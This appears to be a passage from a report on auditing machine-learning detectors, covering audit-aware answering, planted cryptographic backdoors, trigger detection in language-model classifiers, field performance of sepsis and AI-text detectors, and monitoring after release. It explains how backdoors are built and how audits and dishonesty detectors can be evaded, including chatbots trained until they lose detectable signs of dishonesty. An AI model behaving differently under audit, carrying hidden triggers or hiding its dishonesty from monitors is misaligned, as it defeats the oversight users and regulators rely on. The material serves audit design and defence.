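A message with a link score of 0 and an urgency score of 1 has a total of 1, so the detector doesn't flag it. The closest message it would flag lies just beyond a link score of 0.8 and an urgency score of 1.4. The shortest route to the boundary always changes the features in proportion to their weights. Here the link score rises by 0.8 and the urgency score by 0.4, so the weight on links is twice the weight on urgency. If the link score had stayed the same, the weight on links would have to be zero, and changing the links could not affect the answer.

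Other explanations help less. An *anchor* is a region around an input in which the answer stays the same. In the worst case, anchors save no queries, though Yadav and colleagues found that typical anchors saved many. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, and an explanation can list the tests that led to the answer. The auditor may then need as many queries as the tree has tests, but usually needs far fewer.

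The single-query result doesn't extend to neural networks. Their decision boundaries curve, so a feature that makes no difference near one input may matter near another. The result also assumes that the auditor knows the type of model and that the developer gives truthful explanations. An auditor can submit the counterfactual and confirm that the answer changes, but this doesn't prove that no closer counterfactual exists.

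### When the auditor and the users get different models

A black-box audit of an AI system is guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice only if the same model answers the auditor and the users. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can recognise the auditor's queries and answer them differently. Cen and Alur state the guarantee without this condition. They contrast AI with human decision-makers, who can behave differently when they know that someone is auditing them.

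Two papers analyse this problem for fairness audits, which check whether a system treats groups of people equally. Their measure is *demographic parity*, the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive answer. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, the difference is 20 percentage points.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the platform receives all of the auditor's queries at once and knows what they are. The platform works out the answers it would normally give, then changes as few as possible to make the groups look equal. The auditor tries to catch this by comparing the answers with labelled data. If an unusually large share is wrong, the auditor concludes that the platform has altered them.

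They first prove that the check is useless if the platform knows what the auditor will accept. As long as some set of answers is both fair and accurate enough, the platform can return that set. The platform can therefore always fool an auditor who relies on a public dataset.

They then tested private datasets, using photographs of celebrities and census records on employment. The platform could still hide differences of 10 to 20 points between the groups, which in nearly every case was all of the model's unfairness. When they varied the number of audited cases from 100 to 5,000, the amount the platform could hide fell to zero for only one of the four plotted combinations of model and task, in which the task was detecting whether a person in a photograph is smiling.

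How much accuracy the platform loses by closing a gap between groups depends on how hard the task is. Suppose the lender's model approves 300 of 500 people in one group and 200 of 500 in the other. Changing 100 answers, a tenth of the total, closes the gap. If the model is unsure about many people, the platform can change those answers, and about half of the changes will correct a wrong answer, so overall accuracy hardly falls. When the task is easy, the model has few uncertain cases, so most of the changes will introduce obvious errors.

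This check doesn't work for an audit of a detector's miss rate. A developer has to make some answers less accurate to hide unfairness, but more accurate to hide misses. The developer could do this by answering the auditor with a larger, slower model, or by having people read the test cases. When the auditor compared those answers with correct labels, the substitute would look like an excellent detector.

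In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues study a platform that answers the audit honestly and then replaces the model. They assume that the new model must repeat every answer from the audit, because the auditor could send the same queries again. They ask how much the fairness measure can still change under that restriction.

If the platform's type of model can fit any pattern of answers, the largest possible change is

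2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

Demographic parity can range from −1 to 1, so the largest possible change is 2. After an auditor has queried a tenth of each group, the platform can still change it by up to 1.8. This limit depends only on how many people the auditor queries from each group, so no method of choosing them is better than random sampling. Random sampling still measures the model accurately at the time of the audit, but it places almost no limit on how much the platform can change demographic parity later.

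The platform loses little accuracy by using this freedom. The researchers compared the most accurate version of each type of model with the version that was hardest to audit in this sense. In 10 of 12 combinations of model type and dataset, choosing the harder version reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the two larger datasets, though, the most accurate versions were easy to audit, so a developer who cares only about accuracy probably wouldn't pick a hard-to-audit one by accident.

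The same reasoning applies to a detector. A developer could store the right answers for the audited cases and use a cheaper model for everything else. Repeating the old queries would not reveal the substitution, so the auditor needs new cases for each check.

Neither paper measures how often companies do this. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention two cases involving Meta. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in data the company had given them. In the other, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently during a study than before it. Such discrepancies show that audited behaviour can differ from ordinary behaviour, but they don't show that anyone intended to mislead.

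### Tying the audit to one version

An auditor can prevent the developer from substituting a different detector during the test by running the detector on their own computers, as NIST does. They can identify what they tested by recording a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files, which changes if anyone alters them. The hash should cover the weights, the threshold and the code that prepares the inputs, since a change to any of these can change which inputs the detector flags. But a hash doesn't show which files the developer's servers use after the audit.

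To check that customers are getting the audited version, the auditor can collect real inputs with the answers that customers received, and run the same inputs through the audited version. If 3,000 random records all match, fewer than 0.1% of the answers differ, with 95% confidence. This test can miss a large difference when the property is rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a fraud, and a replacement detector misses half of the frauds that the audited version flags. The two then disagree on about one message in 2,000, and a sample of 3,000 will show no mismatch 22% of the time. The auditor should therefore compare answers on a separate sample of known frauds as well. The records should come from customers where possible, because a developer could edit its own logs.

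An auditor who can reach the detector only through the developer's servers can make audit queries harder to recognise by sending them through ordinary customer accounts, a few at a time and without warning. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit, which gives a dishonest platform time to prepare. They also mention two systems, Confidential-PROFITT and FairProof, that use cryptography to show that a platform answers faithfully during an audit. Both need the platform's cooperation, and companies have not yet adopted them.

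### Triggers that an auditor can't find

These measures ensure that users get the audited detector, but they don't help if the developer has planted a failure in it. A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a hidden feature of the input that makes the detector give an answer the developer chose.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest developer can plant triggers that no efficient test will detect. Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell a service that tells applicants how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves them. The bank would see nothing unusual in its accuracy tests.

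The black-box version of the theorem uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a piece of data, but anyone can check it. The developer adds a component that checks whether some minor digits of the input form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, the component changes the answer. Otherwise, the original model's answer is unchanged.

A developer can alter any existing classifier, without its training data, so that an auditor who can only submit inputs would have to forge a digital signature to find one on which the altered model differs from the original. Even someone who has seen several inputs that trigger the difference can't make a new one. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security also relies on.

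An auditor who can read the weights might notice the extra component, but the white-box version of the theorem rules out detection for certain kinds of model, even if the auditor also has the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method that chooses many random directions, computes the value of a wave along each one for a given input, and learns a weighted sum of those values. A dishonest developer draws the directions from a distribution with a hidden pattern and otherwise follows the method exactly. Moving an input by a secret amount then shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each value and therefore of the sum, changing the model's answer.

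The directions look like ordinary random numbers to an observer without the secret. Detecting the pattern would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, using a different assumption. They leave open whether the white-box result extends to other popular training methods, and their proofs don't cover modern language models.

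The theorem affects the search claim, because the developer could fool the detector on any input even if everyone else has searched and found nothing. It doesn't affect error rates in ordinary use, because triggered inputs almost never occur by chance. A detector that catches 3,000 randomly sampled frauds still has a low miss rate on frauds from the same population.

The theorem shows what a malicious developer could do, but not how often developers do it. It gives no reason to think that an honest developer's detector contains a planted trigger, though such a detector may still have accidental weaknesses that a search can find. The theorem also doesn't show that every planted trigger is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that attackers who plant triggers by corrupting the training data will probably leave detectable traces.

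The result also limits what anyone can prove about robustness. Suppose a training method produces detectors with no failures near any input. If someone can plant an undetectable trigger in these detectors, the altered version will have a failure near every input, and no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust one. Certificates from randomized smoothing avoid this problem because they apply to the smoothed detector, not the original. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest smoothing to neutralise triggers if the user knows how large a change the trigger makes. But a developer who knows what noise the user will add can plant a trigger that survives it.

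Users can also try to remove a trigger by training the model a little further, but the signature-based trigger can survive this. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites 2025 work by Goldwasser and colleagues on removing triggers without first detecting them.

### Checking how the detector was trained

If an auditor can't find a trigger in the finished detector, they can try to check that the developer trained it honestly. Repeating the whole training run would take a lot of computation, but checking a calculation can take much less than doing it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The auditor picks a random list r of zeros and ones and checks whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. If C is wrong, this check catches the error at least half the time. The chance that a wrong table passes 20 checks, each with a new random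 list, is at most one in a million. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, one check takes thousands of times less work than multiplying them by the usual method.

Interactive proofs extend this idea to more complicated calculations. The auditor, called the verifier, asks the developer, called the prover, unpredictable questions about the work. An honest prover can convince the verifier, but a dishonest one will almost certainly fail. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss using these proofs to verify that a company ran a training program correctly.

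A proof that the developer followed the program isn't enough, because the developer can plant the white-box triggers by tampering only with the random numbers the program uses. The verifier must therefore supply these numbers, get a proof that the developer drew them properly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Producing the proof takes the developer considerably more work than training the model.

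The auditor also needs to know which program the developer should have run, which is a harder problem. The correct program is clear when a customer specifies the training method and only rents computing power. But most detector developers choose the data and the method themselves, and a dishonest one could faithfully run a program designed to plant a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case to future work.

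### Catching triggered inputs in use

Another approach is to watch for triggered inputs after deployment, whether or not anyone knows that the detector has a trigger. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested this on language models that classify texts and give a short reason for each answer. The attacker corrupts the data for fine-tuning, the last stage of training, so that the model gives the attacker's chosen label to any text with a hidden word, phrase or sentence.

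The idea is that the trigger changes the label but not the content of the text, so the model's reason may no longer match what the text says. Liu and Zou calculate a score for this mismatch:

drift = 1 − the larger of (share of the reason's content words that appear in the text) and (similarity of the reason to the closest clause in the text)

If a review says "the acting was dull" and the model labels it positive because of "an uplifting story", neither "uplifting" nor "story" appears in the text, so the drift is high. The auditor runs the model on 256 ordinary texts and sets the threshold so that about 5% of them exceed it. Each label has its own threshold, so the auditor compares scores only among texts that the model gave the same label. The auditor doesn't need examples of the trigger or access to the weights.

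Liu and Zou tested two models with seven billion parameters, five datasets and four kinds of trigger, for 40 combinations. Without the check, at least 98.7% of triggered texts got the attacker's label. In 37 of the combinations, fewer than 2% both got that label and passed the check. The false alarm rate was at most 3.7%. The drift score's AUROC was at least 0.94 in all but one combination, where it was 0.749 and half of the attacks got through. The method did better than every earlier one they compared it with.

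Those attackers had not prepared for the check. In a separate test on news articles with one of the models, the attacker also trained the model to give reasons that matched the text. The AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, about what guessing would give. Liu and Zou then added a more demanding check, in which they had the model quote its evidence and classified the quotations and other parts of the text separately. This raised the AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.67, but 46% to 63% of the attacks still got through at a threshold that rejected 10% of ordinary texts, and 43% to 51% got through at one that rejected 20%.

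The result is weak partly because the corrupted model still judges its own evidence. Using a separate model as the judge might help, but would take more computation. Liu and Zou recommend using the method to choose texts for human review, not to block them automatically. If one text in 10,000 carried a trigger, a check with a 3% false alarm rate would still send reviewers about 300 ordinary texts for every one with a trigger.

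## Does a passed audit predict how the detector performs in use?

An audit measures a detector on particular inputs, at one threshold and on one date. Its results can be correct but still poorly predict how the detector performs under other conditions. The same is true of a maker's own tests, and outside testers have sometimes got very different results from those the maker advertised.

### Two products that outsiders tested

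Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission issued a complaint alleging that this claim was false, misleading or unsupported. According to the complaint, independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The complaint also alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic text, whereas customers were submitting marketing material.

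These are allegations. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, and this case ended in a settlement, without a ruling on the facts. In August 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to approve the final order, which forbids Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

The 53% figure measures recall. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) gives it as the detector's accuracy on AI-generated non-academic text, but reports no false alarm rate. An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", which is true only if the detector also flagged about half of the human-written texts. A detector with 53% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would be far better than a coin toss, though its recall would still be far below 98%.

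The Epic Sepsis Model is built into the patient records of hundreds of US hospitals. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

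Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers says that the two sides define the onset of sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition relied on billing codes. The researchers did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

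The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients in which the model appeared accurate when the researchers counted predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. Clinicians already suspected sepsis by then, so an audit that counts such late alerts will overstate how much the detector helps.

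Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, setting the threshold in each to give 60% recall.

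| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the outside test's results were broadly in line with the maker's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version also did better than the old one on every measure in every system. But the 60% recall excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count had come back, because the model gives no reliable score until then. Counting them as misses lowers recall at Michigan to about 42%.

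Results for other hospital tools are similarly mixed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models had lower and more variable AUROCs in outside studies than in Epic's own figures. The review covered 22 studies and 2.3 million patients, and no model's average AUROC exceeded 0.79, according to TechTarget. By contrast, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, developed at Duke University's health system, in a different system's emergency departments. Its AUROC there was 0.906 to 0.960 over 205,005 visits.

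### Independent tests of AI-text detectors

Two other commercial AI-text detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, have done much better in independent tests than Workado's did in the test in the Workado complaint. False alarms are fairly easy to measure because text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was almost certainly written by a person.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran both detectors on essays by applicants to an American master's programme. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts of academic papers. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) used texts from RAID, a public benchmark, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used archived web pages from a control period.

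| Human-written text | What counts as a flag | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 texts from RAID | Label "AI" | 0% | 0% |
| 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | Score of at least 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 20,100 web pages | Label "AI" | 0.01% | not tested |
| Essays, 2020–22, per essay | Label "AI" (GPTZero: high confidence) | 0.0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Same essays, per applicant | Same | 0.2–0.5% | 0.5–1.4% |
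| Same essays, per applicant | "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 6.3–11.9% | 4.7–6.8% |

The clean results on small samples are limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 200 texts puts the rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence, and the makers may have trained the detector on RAID. The 20,100 web pages provide stronger evidence. The detector raised two false alarms on them, while an open model flagged 1,593.

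The false alarm rate for the essays depends heavily on what counts as a flag. Each applicant submitted at least five essays, and one false alarm is enough to put an honest applicant under suspicion, so the rate per applicant is several times the rate per essay. Counting essays labeled "mixed" as flagged raises it much further. Unlike some earlier work on AI detectors, Isley and colleagues found no higher false alarm rate for international applicants or for those who had taken English tests.

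Recall varies more. Pangram caught 70.8% of machine-written texts in languages other than English, against 36.3% for the open model. When Karr and colleagues had a language model write new abstracts from the body of a paper, Pangram missed under 3% and GPTZero about 15%. In *Synthetic Sources*, both caught all 200 texts from recent models. In a 2025 study, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written, so an estimate of how common AI-written news is could change by about a fifth depending on the detector.

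Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of the abstracts from 2023–25, ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. They suggest that the detectors respond to the long, academic words common in some fields. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, which presumably used similar vocabulary. Some recent theologians may have used AI, so these figures are less damaging to Pangram than they look.

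They also had a language model rewrite human abstracts to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which went beyond correcting grammar. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15. Whether these are false alarms depends on the target property. A detector of AI wording should flag them, but a detector of students who have not done their own work should not. A university that buys the first kind of detector to catch such students will punish people wrongly even if the detector makes no mistakes.

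### Why performance changes in use

A lower base rate reduces precision even if the detector's error rates stay the same, but the base rate is rarely the only thing that changes. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but precision was higher, 20% against 13%, because the false alarm rate was much lower. If sepsis had been as common there as at Michigan, precision would have been nearly 40%.

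The error rates differed partly because the patients were different. Wong and colleagues think the model recognises sepsis more easily when it begins before admission than when it develops in hospital, where patients often have several other problems. The first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with multiple conditions, as Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Its AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

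Inputs can also change when someone prepares them differently. Isley and colleagues removed headers, formatting marks and essay questions from the applicants' files before their final analysis. This changed the detector's label for 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of which had previously been labelled AI-written. An audit on cleaned text would not measure how a detector performs on files that still contain the question.

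Thresholds may not transfer either. The threshold that gave 60% recall was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed more cases using Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms using Michigan's. Each health system had tuned the model on its own patients, so the same score could mean a different risk at each one.

Makers also update their detectors. The newspaper, essay, abstract and web studies appeared within about a year of one another but used versions 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 4 of Pangram. Old versions can remain in use. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used Epic's first sepsis model, while 95 used the second. The 2026 results don't apply to the first model.

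Finally, people have to respond to the flags. With Epic's second model, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours leaves fewer alerts, but most are still false. If tired staff ignore half of the correct alerts, a detector with 60% recall helps no more patients than one with 30% recall would if staff acted on every alert.

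Trusting a detector too much causes different harm. A nurse who is reassured by the absence of an alert may watch a patient less closely, so a miss does more damage than it would have without the detector. At GPTZero's average false-positive rate per applicant, a university that treats a flag as proof would wrongly accuse about eight in every 1,000 honest applicants. Karr and colleagues recommend that reviewers also look at drafts and revision histories and ask the author to explain the work.

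### A better detection score can lead to a worse outcome

A detector with good scores in use may still do little to improve the outcome its users care about. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, showed this with detectors that look for wrong labels in training data. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, in which an attacker had changed 1,500 labels to plant a trigger in any model trained on the set. The trigger was a faint wave pattern, and adding it to a photograph of a dog made the model call the dog a cat about 95% of the time.

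They used each detector to rank the photographs by suspicion and deleted the 2,728 most suspicious. Then they trained a new model on the rest and measured how often the trigger still worked.

| Detector | AUROC | Precision averaged across thresholds | Trigger still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
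| Prototypes | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototypes | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

The neighbour methods compare each photograph's label with the labels of similar photographs. The prototype methods compare the photograph with an average for each class. Confident Learning, an established method, uses a classifier's predicted probabilities.

The two detectors with the lowest AUROC gave the safest models. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 photographs, but only the order near the top affects which ones get deleted. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and it correctly favours the prototype methods. It doesn't reliably predict smaller differences. Neighbour similarity beat neighbour disagreement on both detection measures, but the trigger worked slightly more often after deletion with neighbour similarity, and the same happened with another pair of classes.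 The difference between the two prototype methods is small enough to be due to chance.

AUROC correctly ranked trimmed prototypes above Confident Learning on two of the four pairs of classes the researchers tested. They also studied only one attack on one set of images. But the reasoning applies to any detector whose users can act on only a few cases, and an auditor should measure the final outcome where possible. For a sepsis detector, that outcome would be whether fewer patients die, which Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure.

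### Selecting systems with a detector or training against it

A chatbot developer can train several chatbots and release one that a detector of dishonest answers doesn't flag, or use the detector during training and penalise the chatbot for every flag. The detector remains more useful when the developer uses it only to choose which chatbot to release.

Suppose 20 out of every 100 chatbots the developer might train are honest, and the detector flags 90% of dishonest chatbots and 5% of honest ones. Then 19 honest and 8 dishonest chatbots pass, so a chatbot that passes has about a 70% chance of being honest. Selecting chatbots with the detector doesn't change them, so its error rates still apply.

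Training against the detector changes the chatbots until it stops flagging them. Some of the dishonest ones may become honest, but others may lose only the signs that the detector responds to. If all 80 dishonest chatbots lose only those signs, every chatbot passes and only 20% are honest, the same share as without a detector. In that case, training has found the detector's misses, much as an adaptive attacker would.

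Detectors lose much of their recall when someone optimises against them. In Dey and Islam's study, an attacker chose which labels to change to stay below the trimmed-prototype detector's threshold. That detector found only 1.4% of the changed labels, while the neighbour-disagreement detector found 58.5%. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, a program sold for evading AI-text detectors. Pangram had missed 14% to 19% of the abstracts before this, and GPTZero had missed 38% to 44%. Both missed at least 96% afterwards.

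The main objection to relying on selection is that the candidates may all be honest or all be dishonest. The 70% figure is correct only if each chatbot's honesty is independent of the others', but a developer who uses similar data and methods for all of them may get similar results every time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they are all honest and an 80% chance that they are all dishonest, and the developer keeps training new ones until one passes. A dishonest chatbot gets past the detector one time in ten, so one will eventually pass in either case. The released chatbot then has only a 20% chance of being honest, the same as if the developer had not used the detector.

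The developer can avoid this by counting the failures. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a dishonest chatbot as an honest one, so in this example a single flag raises the chance that all the chatbots are dishonest from 80% to almost 99%. The developer should then change the training method rather than just try again. The developer can also keep a separate detector out of training and selection and use it only for the final audit. But if all the chatbots share a habit that hides their dishonesty, both detectors may miss it.

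### Checking the detector after release

The most direct way to monitor a detector is to keep labelling random samples of its flagged and unflagged inputs. The flagged sample gives a quick estimate of precision. If precision is 25%, labelling 200 flagged inputs a week will usually give an estimate between 19% and 31%, so a fall to 10% would be obvious.

Misses take longer to notice when the property is rare, because an elusion test on a few thousand unflagged inputs may find none even after recall has fallen sharply. Sending known frauds through the live system will reveal the drop faster, but only if the detector has stopped recognising familiar kinds of fraud.

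Alerts can also affect the labels. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. An alert might prompt those orders, which would make the detector look more accurate. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched to the new model, so the effect was probably small. Running a new detector silently, with nobody seeing its alerts, avoids the problem. The hospitals couldn't do this because they depended on alerts for patient care, but they did run the old model silently after replacing it.

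A drift alarm is an automatic warning that the inputs, the scores or the number of flags have moved outside their usual range. It needs no labels, so it can run all the time, but it may miss a loss of recall. Suppose a fraud detector with a 1% false alarm rate screens 100,000 messages a day, 100 of them frauds, and its recall falls from 95% to 50%. The number of flags drops from about 1,094 a day to 1,049, and chance alone often moves the daily count by more than that. If fraud nearly doubled at the same time, the number of flags would stay about the same. A rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.5% would add about 500 flags a day and set off the alarm at once.

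Some operators can't label their users' data, because they have promised that no person will read it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests a way to estimate errors under this restriction for guardrails, which are detectors that screen messages to AI services for harmful content and attacks. A second model, trained on public data that people have already labelled, reads each message and the guardrail's decision and predicts whether the decision is right.

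The researchers used three guardrails and 13 datasets, testing on each dataset in turn after training on the others. The guardrails' average accuracy was 58%, 68% and 69%, so someone who trusted every decision would be right that often. The best version, which gave the language model GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples, judged 84%, 79% and 83% of the decisions correctly.

Some versions also gave each decision a probability of being correct, which was useful for ranking decisions. Across all the test data, each guardrail got between 33% and 44% of its decisions wrong. An operator who kept only the 38% to 52% of decisions with the highest probabilities would have had an error rate of 15%, and a stronger model could check the rest. But the researchers found these cut-offs using the test data's labels, which an operator would not have.

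The probabilities were much less useful for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy. Even for the best combination of models, average confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Faulkner and colleagues therefore warn against reading the probabilities as estimates of accuracy in use.

A stricter privacy rule forbids even a model from reading the messages. For this case, the researchers converted each message into a string of 3,072 ones and zeros, with some random noise. Judgements based on these strings were between 0.5 points worse and 3.1 points better than trusting every decision. The researchers have not tested either approach on real user traffic or on a closed commercial guardrail.

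### What an audit statement should contain

An auditor should report enough for readers to judge whether the results apply to their own use. "98% accurate" is not enough, because it omits the population and threshold and combines misses with false alarms. The table shows what a statement about an imaginary fraud detector might contain.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2, with a hash covering the weights, threshold and input-preparation code |
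| Threshold | Flags messages that score above 0.70, the setting customers use |
| Population | English text messages to customers of three UK banks, January to March 2026, with no emails |
| Labels | Two fraud investigators working separately, without seeing the scores; a third settled disagreements |
| Date | Tested 4–22 May 2026 on messages collected after the makers had finished training |
| Misses | 4 of 3,200 randomly sampled frauds; miss rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence |
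| False alarms | 212 of 20,000 harmless messages; rate below 1.2% with 95% confidence |
| Search effort | Four outside testers who could see scores, 160 hours in total; nine confirmed failures using three tactics |
| Void if | The hash changes, the bank adds a new language or channel, weekly precision falls below 5%, or 12 months pass |

The statement should also disclose who paid for the audit and which parts the makers controlled. If it includes a predicted precision, it should give the base rate used, so that a bank with less fraud can recalculate the precision.

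The Workado order similarly requires the company to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim about a detector. According to the FTC, the evidence must also be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", so an old test may not support a new claim.

The conditions that void the statement work only if someone checks them. The bank can compare the hash automatically and calculate weekly precision from its labelled flags. It is harder to write a condition for a new kind of fraud, because the detector may miss it without any change in the number of flags. The statement should therefore name the person who reviews frauds that customers report, and give the number of missed frauds of a new kind that would require another audit.
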